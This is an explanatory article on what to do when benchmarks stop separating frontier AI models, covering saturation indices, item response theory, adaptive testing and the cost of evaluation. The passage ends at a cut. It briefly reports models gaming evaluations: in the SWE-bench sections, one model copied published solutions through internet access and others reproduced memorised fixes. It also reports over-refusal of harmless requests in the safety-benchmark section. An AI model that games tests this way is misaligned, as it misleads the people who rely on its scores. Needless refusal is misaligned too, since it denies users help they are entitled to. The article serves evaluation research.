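# Choosing the next benchmark or stress test when existing evaluations no longer separate frontier AI systems

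## What a benchmark measures and how it stops separating models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to measure and compare what AI models can do. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and governments draw on them when they write policy. Most benchmarks eventually stop separating the frontier systems, meaning the most capable models available at a given time. These models improve until their scores bunch together, and the test no longer shows which one is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 widely used text benchmarks and found that nearly half had reached this state. Evaluators must then choose another test before they know how the models will do on it.

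### Items, scores and ceilings

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. The raw result of any benchmark is a table with a row for each model, a column for each item and a mark in each cell. Teaching material from the Stanford AIMS Lab calls this table the response matrix. A benchmark score reduces each model's row to one number. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) separates three choices in that step: which items to use, how to mark each answer and how to combine the marks. Plain accuracy uses every item, marks each answer 1 or 0 and averages the marks, so a trivial item counts as much as a very hard one.

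The ceiling is the highest score possible on a benchmark. It can be well below 100% because some items have wrong answer keys or no sound answer. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, is an extreme case. Its first version had an error rate of 43% across its three lower tiers, according to Epoch AI, the research group that created it. A flawless mathematician would have scored about 57% on those tiers, so a model at 55% would have had almost no room to improve.

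There is often a floor as well: pure guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question. Epoch AI corrects for both by stretching the scores so that the floor becomes 0 and the ceiling becomes 1:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On a four-option test with 5% faulty items, a score of 88% becomes (88 − 25) / (95 − 25) = 0.90.

### How much of a score is noise

The people who wrote a benchmark could have written other items, and a model would have scored a little differently on those. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the items as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on such a sample and its score on the whole pool. For an accuracy s on n items it is

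SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

and the range within 1.96 standard errors of the score is the 95% confidence interval. A model that scores 90% on 198 items has a standard error of 2.1 points, so its interval runs from about 86% to 94%. With 12,000 items the standard error falls to 0.3 points. With 30 items the formula gives an interval that reaches 101%, which is impossible, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this method altogether below a few hundred items.

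Miller's comparison of two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, shows why the size of a gap is a poor guide by itself to which model is better. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test of 5,000 items, and the standard error of that difference is 0.7 points, so the lead is real. On a coding test of 164 items, Galleon trails by a larger margin, 3.1 points, but the standard error is 2.1 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −7.2 to +1.0, so Dreadnought may not be better at coding. Miller computes these errors from the item-by-item differences between the two models, which removes much of the noise that comes from some items being harder for both. Accounting for items that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, increases the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with such groups, it was 1.34 points once Miller allowed for the grouping, against 0.44 from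 the simple formula.

All this assumes that the evaluator cares about the larger pool of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly these questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on all questions like them). Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is usually the one that matters for choosing a model, because few people need answers to the 198 questions in the benchmark.

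### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Accuracy mixes up how skilled a model is with how hard the items happen to be. Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for human exams, pulls the two apart. Its standard form in AI evaluation is the two-parameter logistic model, which goes back to work by Lord in 1952 and Birnbaum in 1968:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a given model passes a given item. The model's latent ability, θ, is its skill level, which analysts can't observe directly and so infer from which items it passes. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises with ability around that point. Analysts estimate these quantities from the response matrix, so "difficulty" means difficulty for the models tested, which may differ from difficulty for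 people. NIST estimated difficulties for a set of graduate-level science questions from the answers of 22 models, and the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

P rises with ability along an S-shaped curve that is steep around b and flat where P is near zero or one. Suppose two models stay one unit of ability apart, and both take a benchmark of 500 items that all have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. The table compares them as they improve, with their scores treated as independent.

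| Abilities of the two models | Expected scores | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 and −4 | 0.7% and 1.8% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| −0.5 and +0.5 | 37.8% and 62.2% | 24.5 | 3.1 | 8.0 |
| +2 and +3 | 88.1% and 95.3% | 7.2 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| +4 and +5 | 98.2% and 99.3% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The stronger model is as far ahead in ability in the last row as in the second, but its lead in score shrinks from 24 points to one. The noise also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly than the lead, which eventually falls below the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. A test far too hard for both models, as in the first row, fails to separate them for the same reason. Fisher information measures how much an item can reveal about a model at a given ability, and it peaks where that ability equals the item's difficulty.

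Items with high discrimination separate models very well within a narrow range of ability but barely separate them outside it. Raising discrimination from 1 to 3 widens the gap in the second row from 24 points to 64, but shrinks the gap in the third row from 7 points to 0.2. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to eight safety benchmarks and found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each one.

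Real benchmarks also contain items of varying difficulty, so they stop separating models gradually, starting with the easy items. An item that all models pass, or all fail, cannot distinguish between them. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) reports difficulties from −2.06 to 5.67, with a median of 0.41, for 29 models on part of Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test written by experts. The highest estimates may be unreliable because, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, when nearly every model fails an item, the data cannot determine its difficulty and the estimate drifts towards infinity.

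Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the ceiling. Their saturation index measures how tightly the leaders cluster. If the leaders are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant. A saturated benchmark needs harder items or retirement. Stagnation may be due to noise or faulty items, and a stagnant benchmark may start separating models again without any change when better models arrive. The definition excludes human performance because models that have all passed the human level can still differ from one another.

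### Overlap between tests, and stress tests

A harder test is of little use if its results merely repeat what evaluators already know. The usual measure of overlap is the correlation between the results of the same models on two benchmarks, x and y:

r = cov(x, y) / (sd(x) · sd(y))

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two sets of results vary together, and sd is the standard deviation, which measures the spread of each. The correlation runs from −1 to 1. Near 1, models that do well on one test do well on the other; near 0, there is no linear relationship; below 0, models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the abilities they estimated from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests. Both tests correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering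 harmless requests that look harmful. Models strict enough to do well on the first two tests also refuse many of these harmless requests.

Benchmarks measure performance under fixed, ordinary conditions. A stress test is designed to find the conditions under which performance or good conduct breaks down, and it can separate models that a benchmark cannot. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) tested several models on medical cases with images. On cases from the journal JAMA, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 both scored about 84.8%. Without the images, Gemini scored 74.9% and o3 scored 82.7%, a gap of nearly eight points.

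It is less clear which model that favours. A model may score well without the image because the written case contains enough information, or because the model exploits cues unrelated to medicine. On 175 other questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the image, GPT-5 got 37.7% right without it, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The older GPT-4o got 3.4% because it mostly declined to answer, which is arguably what a medical system should do.

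### Ranking, tracking and ruling out

The purpose of an evaluation shapes every later choice, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Ranking today's models requires items whose difficulty is close to the leading models' ability. Tracking progress over time requires a scale that works for both old and new models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, publishes a Progress Index for this purpose, estimated with item response theory so that models released years apart can be compared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly places models and benchmarks on a single scale. Ruling out a danger requires a rule-out evaluation, in which a model's failure is evidence that it lacks a dangerous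 capability.

Imagine that three leading models all score about 95% on a test of breaking into computer systems, and that the evaluator can afford one new test out of three:

- 300 hard puzzles, on which the evaluator expects scores of 35%, 45% and 55%. This is the best choice for ranking. If older models would all score zero, it is a poor one for tracking.
- 400 tasks that range from a few minutes' work to several weeks', on which models from two years ago score 15% and the current three about 60%. This measures progress well and barely ranks the leaders.
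- Ten complete attacks on a simulated company network, which probably no model can finish. For ranking, three zeros are worthless. For ruling out a danger they are the most reassuring result available, as long as the testers worked hard to get the best out of each model.

A model's failure to complete a simulated attack gives only limited reassurance, because ten failures in ten independent attempts are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 26%. If the model does complete the attack, that reassurance is gone, but the result doesn't prove that the model is dangerous outside the simulation.

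### How fast the standard tests turn over

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, and changes to the index give a fair picture of how quickly benchmarks are replaced. In June 2026 the index used nine tests. Version 5, released in late October, kept none of them unchanged (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists fourteen tests as legacy. The descriptions below follow the company's *AI Model Evaluations*.

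| Legacy test | What it tests |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, with 198 questions on which PhD experts reach 65% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects, with 12,000 questions |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics, with the 30 problems of one year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination |
| Humanity's Last Exam (original) | Expert academic knowledge and reasoning, with 2,500 questions |
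| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics in six areas, with 500 problems |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming, with newly published problems |
| SciCode | Writing code for laboratory research problems |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | Reasoning over long documents |
| CritPt | Research-level physics |
| Terminal-Bench Hard and Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Software and system administration tasks in a command-line terminal |
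| FrontierCode 1.1 | Code changes that a project's maintainers would accept |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Technical support in which agent and customer must both act |
| τ³-Banking | Banking customer service with a large knowledge base |

A benchmark can become legacy without being saturated. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond in September 2026 because it was saturated, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already treated GPQA in May as representative of an obsolete kind of test. FrontierCode 1.1, however, was replaced by a newer edition. Artificial Analysis also removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench from its index in January 2026 in favour of tests closer to paid work, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. The original Humanity's Last Exam, intended as the final closed-ended academic test, appeared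 in January 2025 and stayed in the index until October 2026.

Any replacement benchmark will probably stop separating models too. Before paying for one, an evaluator needs to know whether it separates the leading models by more than noise, whether it will keep doing so as they improve, whether its results could be predicted from existing scores, and whether those results would matter to the decision at hand.

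## Testing whether a benchmark still separates the leading models

When the top five scores on a leaderboard lie within two points of each other, the models may be equally good, or the test may be too small or too faulty to tell them apart. Benchmark papers rarely establish which is true. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Evaluators usually have to check this themselves, and can make a first pass using only the published scores and the number of test items.

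### The saturation index

The index that Akhtar and colleagues propose takes four steps:

1. Take the scores of the top five models, written as fractions from s₁ (the best) to s₅.
2. Estimate the noise in the gap between the first and the fifth: SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α ), where n is the number of items and α is a setting between 0 and 1, by default 0.5.
3. Divide the gap by the noise to get the normalised range: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
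4. Convert R to a number between 0 and 1: S = exp(−R²).

S equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues sort the values into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high.

If the best model on a 500-item test scores 80.9% and the fifth scores 79.6%, the gap is 1.3 points. With α = 0.5, the 500 items count as only √500, or about 22. The standard error is then 11.9 points, so R is 0.013 / 0.119 = 0.11 and S is 0.99, which is very high saturation. With α = 1, all 500 items count, so the standard error drops to 2.5 points, R rises to 0.52 and S falls to 0.77, which is one saturation bin lower.

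Akhtar and colleagues chose the smaller exponent (α = 0.5) because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full item count (α = 1), the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would look unsaturated almost automatically. They report that the choice hardly affects the benchmarks' ranking by saturation, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two settings. However, only 18.3% of the benchmarks (11 of 60) stay in the same bin.

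This is easy to check on the five cases where they publish the full calculation, because changing α from 0.5 to 1 raises S to the power √n.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S with α = 0.5 | S with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | 0.0002 (very low) |
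| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.0001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | under 0.0001 (very low) |

The five benchmarks keep their order, as the claim about rankings predicts, but all of them change bins. Benchmarks of very different sizes can still swap places. For example, a 12,000-item test falls from S = 0.95 to 0.004, while a 30-item test falls from 0.80 to only 0.29. Akhtar and colleagues also say that most changes are between neighbouring bins, but only two of these five benchmarks move to a neighbouring bin.

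I would not read the bins literally under either setting. LiveCodeBench counts as highly saturated by default, yet with the ordinary standard error its first model leads its fifth by 2.9 standard errors, which is a clear difference. Setting α = 1 can make a benchmark look less saturated than it is. If five models were exactly equal and had independent noise, the first would finish about 1.6 standard errors ahead of the fifth by luck alone, and S would be about 0.07, or "low saturation". The index is useful for choosing which benchmarks in a long list to examine first.

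### Saturation or stagnation

A high S shows only that the leading models' scores are close together. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so S does not measure how much room is left above that score. MATH-500 and LiveBench both have very high S values, but MATH-500 is saturated, with a best score of 99.2%, while LiveBench is stagnant, with a best score of about 79%.

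Some benchmarks may permanently fail to separate the leading models. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the same index to benchmarks for code, mathematics, question answering and writing. Top scores were nearly perfect on all the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks, but on most of the writing benchmarks the leaders bunched well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that the best answer to a writing task depends partly on the reader's taste, which no model can infer from the prompt. If so, better models won't restore the separation, but poor graders could also have caused the bunching.

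### What the 60-benchmark study found

Akhtar and colleagues started with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 model reports by major developers and added others from highly cited papers. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring and usable leaderboards, then filled gaps in the sample, for example with multilingual tests. Twenty-three researchers annotated the final 60 benchmarks for 14 properties, such as age, size, language and how the items were made.

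Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. These counts use α = 0.5. Changing α moves most benchmarks to a different saturation bin, so the "nearly half" figure depends on that choice.

In a regression on all the properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this raw trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, but the formula for S includes the number of items, n. Making a test 16 times as long would lower S from 0.77 to 0.35 if the top scores stayed the same. Larger tests do measure more precisely, but the regression can't show how much of the association goes beyond this arithmetic.

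The study found no evidence that keeping test items private protects a benchmark from saturation, but with only four private benchmarks in the sample, it was unlikely to detect any effect. If two of four are saturated, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The study also found no meaningful difference between 28 closed-ended benchmarks (such as multiple choice) and 31 open-ended ones, which is a better-balanced comparison. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, which is promising, but the groups differed so much in age overall that Akhtar and colleagues treat the result with caution.

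### Comparing models item by item

The saturation index compares two averages as if the models had sat different exams. An item-by-item comparison is more precise because both models find many of the same items hard. In Miller's formula, the error of the difference is

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 · r · SE(A) · SE(B) )

where r is the correlation between the two models' item scores. In the 500-item example each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Treating them as independent gives an error of 2.5 points for the difference, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 1.8.

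With that correlation, the two models agree on about 421 of the 500 items, and those items contain no evidence about which is better. Of the 79 on which they disagree, the leader gets about 43 right and the other model about 36. A fair coin flipped 79 times would often produce a split at least that uneven, so the 1.3-point lead is still not significant.

Leaderboards often omit the item-by-item results that this method requires. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses more than 100,000 pairs of models to derive a rule of thumb that works without them. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference is about as large as that of a single model's score, which is what a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results implies. A reader can therefore be sceptical of any lead smaller than twice the leader's standard error.

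*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses an earlier, stricter measure of separation, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The share was 87.4% on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, and 22.6% on the older MT-Bench. But the 20 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to much weaker open models, so most pairs were easy to separate. Arena-Hard-Auto left 24 of the 190 pairs unseparated. The top seven models form only 21 pairs, so a test could in principle score 87.4% without separating any of them. Evaluators interested in frontier models should compute the share for the leading models alone.

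The choice of method makes a large difference to the lead a model needs. These are the thresholds for the 500-item example:

| Method | Lead needed (points) |
|---|---|
| Item-by-item comparison, correlation 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Comparison of two averages | 4.9 |
| Non-overlapping 95% intervals | 7.0 |
| 1.96 × the saturation index's standard error, α = 0.5 | 23 |

A raw spread of scores has no such threshold. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), for instance, divides the top five models' spread on an old benchmark by their spread on a new one, and this ratio does not account for noise.

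### Faulty items and the false ceiling

All these methods assume that answers are scored correctly. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability for two years, shows what happens when they aren't. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and passes if its change satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks to remove unfair ones.

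The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution fails if it gives the function another name. Other tests checked for features outside the description, such as a task whose tests cover three bugs when the description covers only one.

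The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, and all the other tasks were sound, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. A score of 80.9% would then leave about three points of headroom rather than 19. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI selected the tasks by their failures, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out.

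A model can score above a false ceiling if it has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a certain parameter had appeared in version 4.1 of the software. The tests required that parameter, but the task description didn't mention it. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and each reproduced the original fix or details of the task text for some of them. A higher score near a false ceiling may therefore reflect better memory for the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

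Some of the tests were also too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for half of the tasks and applied them to the top 30 systems. About one in five solutions that had passed now failed, the best score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the top system dropped to fifth place. Stronger tests can introduce new errors, and Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests in 53 tasks that were tied to the details of the original fix. Even so, the changed ranking suggests that faulty marking had affected the order of the leaders as well as their scores.

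### When to repair a test and when to look for another

If noise is the main problem, more items or repeated runs may be enough. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real lead of size δ, Miller's formula comes to

n = 7.85 · v / δ²

where v is the variance of the item-by-item difference between the models. In the running example v is 0.16, and confirming a lead of 1.3 points would take about 7,400 items. A lead of 4 points would take about 800. An evaluator should decide how small a lead would matter before paying for new items.

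Repeated runs average out the variation in a model's answers to the same item, without requiring new items. Wang found that this variation is usually the larger part of the noise in paired comparisons. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of items was typically less than half the standard error from variation in the answers. If the ratio were exactly one half in the 500-item example, the smallest reliably detectable lead would be 5.0 points with one run per item, 2.6 with ten runs and 2.2 with an unlimited number. Ten runs are therefore well worth doing if they are cheap, but beyond that only adding items will help much.

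Correcting the reference answers is the right repair when the leading models' remaining failures are concentrated in faulty items. Auditing those failures first is efficient, but an auditor should also sample the passes, because reviewing only failures can't reveal tests that accept wrong answers. Deleting a faulty item that every model fails makes the benchmark's maximum score more realistic but doesn't help separate the models. Fixing the item may help, if some models can then pass it and others can't.

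*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair of SWE-Bench Pro that fixed 391 of its 731 tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review, and a second engineer checked each revised instruction by solving the task from the text alone. Dan and colleagues also cut off internet access after one model had copied published solutions on 351 tasks. Without access to those solutions, the model passed only 237 of the 351.

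After the repair, the leading models scored close to the maximum. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. The saturation index is 0.98 for the top two systems and 0.74 for the top three, but only 0.47 for the top five, because the fifth trails by 3.8 points. Opus 5 failed four tasks, so even a flawless model could not beat it by a significant margin in a single run. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but the same two models are only three tasks apart. The repaired test still separates weaker or cheaper systems well, so it remains useful for comparing them.

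At that point an evaluator who wants to rank the leaders needs another test. They also need one when detecting the smallest lead that matters would require more items than anyone can write, or when the models have learned the answers in training. Repeated runs on a leaked test only measure the models' memory more precisely, and new items from the same public source may have leaked too.

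## Estimating how much a candidate test would reveal

An evaluator who needs another test usually has several candidates but can run only one or two. To choose, the evaluator has to estimate how much each would reduce uncertainty about the leading models. If other models have already taken a test, the evaluator can use item response theory to make that estimate for each item.

### Fisher information

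Let u be 1 if a model passes an item and 0 if it fails. Under the two-parameter model, the logarithm of the probability of the observed answer is u·log P + (1 − u)·log(1 − P). The slope of this quantity with respect to ability works out to a(u − P), which is how hard the answer pushes the ability estimate up or down. Fisher information is the variance of that push. Since u has variance P(1 − P),

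I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the model has a 50% chance of passing, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. It is highest at 50% because the result is hardest to predict there, and an expected pass barely changes the estimate. On four-option questions, guessing raises the most informative pass rate to about 68% and lowers the maximum information from 0.25a² to about 0.15a², where a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones.

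Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred items with discrimination a = 1 give a standard error of 0.20 at a 50% pass rate and 0.46 at a 95% pass rate.

Suppose two models are 0.5 logits apart, where the logit is the unit of the ability scale. Both models take 100 items with a = 1, so one extra logit multiplies a model's odds of passing an item by about 2.7. The evaluator treats the two models' scores as independent.

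| | Items centred between the models | Items 3 logits easier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected scores | 43.8% and 56.2% | 94.0% and 96.3% |
| Gap (points) | 12.4 | 2.3 |
| Standard error of the gap (points) | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Gap ÷ standard error (z) | 1.8 | 0.75 |
| Items for an 80% chance of confirming the lead | 250 | 1,400 |

The easier test needs about 5.6 times as many items to give the same evidence. Fisher information gives almost the same ratio without simulation, because an item at the midpoint provides 0.25 units and an item 3 logits easier provides 0.045.

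### Expected information gain

Fisher information describes an item at one assumed ability. Before the test, however, the evaluator knows only which abilities are more plausible than others. Expected information gain is the average drop in uncertainty over all the results that might occur:

EIG = H(before the test) − average H(after the test)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) gives the formal definition, the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the result, and traces it to Lindley's 1956 work. The unknown quantity can be a model's ability or its rank. If the evaluator in the example knows that the models are 0.5 logits apart but has no idea which one leads, the uncertainty is one bit. On average, the 100 centred items would remove about 0.86 bits of it, and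 the 100 easy ones about 0.32.

When the evaluator's estimate of ability is already narrow and bell-shaped, the expected gain from one more item is roughly proportional to its Fisher information, so both measures lead to the same choice of item. They can lead to different choices early in a test, or when the plausible abilities fall into separate clusters. Suppose a new model has an 80% chance of matching its predecessor, at ability 0, and a 20% chance of being 3 logits better. Its expected ability is 0.6. The evaluator can choose between two items with a = 2, at difficulties 0.6 and 1.5. Fisher information at 0.6 is 1.0 for the first item and 0.49 for the second, so an evaluator using that measure would pick the first. But the model's ability is either 0 or 3, and the second item lies midway between them. On average, it would remove 0.50 of the initial 0.72 bits of uncertainty, against 0.32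 for the first.

*Adjoint-Compatible Surrogates of the Expected Information Gain for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) notes that, in general, designs based on Fisher information can fail to maximise what an experiment reveals. The practical difference may be modest. *Active Inference with People* (2026) compared choosing items by Fisher information with choosing them by expected information gain, in simulated tests in which 200 participants each took ten items. Expected information gain clearly improved the estimates of item difficulty when the pool of items was large. Most work on AI models uses Fisher information, which is easier to compute.

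### Adaptive testing

Adaptive testing, which comes from educational exams, uses these measures to choose items one at a time:

1. Start with a provisional estimate of the model's ability.
2. Find the unused item with the most information at that estimate.
3. Run the model on the item and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

Hofmann and colleagues call their version Fluid Benchmarking. They estimated item parameters from the results of 102 models and then tested six others, each saved at between 61 and 94 points during training. To check validity, they ranked the saved versions on one benchmark and compared those ranks with the ranks on another benchmark of the same skill. When they scored ten random items by plain accuracy, the ranks differed by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random items by latent ability reduced the difference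 to 14.1, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it further to 10.1. With 500 items the three figures were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so adaptive selection hardly affected validity on a long test, though it still halved the fluctuation in scores from one saved version to the next.

The number of items needed to measure a model also varies. Hofmann and colleagues stopped one test when the standard error of the ability estimate fell below the typical ability gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. That took about 20 items early in the model's training and more than 80 midway through. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used a similar stopping rule, with item parameters estimated from the results of about 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with 5,600 items, 41 adaptively chosen items estimated ability with an average error of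 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items.

An evaluator who only wants a ranking can stop even sooner, because models that are far apart need little testing. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, compute the chance that model i is better than model j as

Φ( (θᵢ − θⱼ) / √(SEᵢ² + SEⱼ²) )

where Φ converts a z value into a probability. Testing continues only for neighbours in the ranking whose order is still uncertain at 95% confidence. The method also works for translations, summaries and other outputs with graded scores. Balkır and colleagues replace the pass or fail with a score whose variance is kμ(1 − μ), where μ is the expected score and k is a noise level estimated from earlier models. They use μ(1 − μ)/k as the information in an item, which again peaks at an expected score of 0.5.

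The method was tested on 21 models and nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, ranking four held-out models at a time. With 2% as many items as a full evaluation, its rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.75 with the full results, which corresponds to about 88% of pairs in the right order. The same number of randomly chosen items gave 0.62. When the method ranked one model above another, it was right 99% of the time, but it left 51% of pairs tied, compared with 26% on the full benchmark.

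### Measuring several abilities

A single number can't describe a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in coding. Multidimensional item response theory gives each model several abilities and each item a set of loadings, which state how much the item depends on each ability. Information then becomes a matrix, and its inverse approximates the remaining uncertainty about all the abilities together. Evaluators need a rule for reducing that uncertainty to one number. D-optimality shrinks its overall volume by choosing the item with the largest value of

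P(1 − P) · αᵀ I⁻¹ α

where α holds the item's loadings multiplied by its discrimination and I is the information matrix so far. V-optimality chooses the item that most reduces the error in predicting performance on a stated set of target tasks.

Suppose earlier items have given 20 units of information about mathematics and 5 about coding, and the next item could test either one with a 50% chance of a pass. If each item has a loading of 1 on its own subject, the D-optimality value is 0.25/20 = 0.0125 for the mathematics item and 0.25/5 = 0.05 for the coding item, so the coding item is the better choice. V-optimality also favors coding if the target tasks depend equally on both abilities. It favors mathematics only when mathematics has more than about 15 times the weight of coding in the target tasks. V-optimality therefore suits an evaluator who knows what the model will be used for, while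 D-optimality suits one who wants a general profile.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested V-optimality on 65 models and 109,564 items from 27 benchmarks. From a new model's answers to 16 items, they predicted its scores on 112 tasks it had not taken, with an average error below 7 points. When they chose a fixed set of items in advance, ordinary one-ability item response theory did about as well as the more elaborate statistical model for sets of up to 32 items, and a plain regression predicted better than both at 1,024.

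### Information per dollar

Items differ in price as well as in information. Krumdick and colleagues found that one kind of table-reasoning item cost 60 times as much to run as a question about world religions. They therefore divided each item's information by its expected cost in tokens (the units of text that models process and that developers charge for):

value of an item = information / expected cost

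This reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the items that used the fewest tokens did not work, because many of them revealed little. Most of these results come from models that do not reason at length before answering. Current frontier systems do, so the number of tokens an item uses also depends on how long the model reasons.

Less informative items can be the better purchase if they are cheap enough. In the example of two models 0.5 logits apart, the test needs either 250 centred items or 1,400 easy ones, so a centred item is worth up to 5.6 times the price of an easy one. If centred items cost $4 each to run and easy ones cost $0.50, the centred test costs $1,000 and the easy one costs $700.

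The cost of testing also depends on the model. When two neighbours in a ranking are hard to separate, testing either one helps, so Balkır and colleagues test the model with the highest SE² / ((n + 1) · c), where n is the number of items it has already taken and c is its cost per item. Their stopping and allocation rules cost 39% less than giving every model the same number of items, while τ fell from 0.78 to 0.75.

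These savings don't account for the work of estimating the item parameters. Balkır and colleagues calculate that their method yields a net saving only after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset, far more than most evaluators of frontier systems will run before the test is out of date. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) shows that a model's other scores often predict its result on a new test, so some tests aren't worth running.

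### When simpler selection does as well

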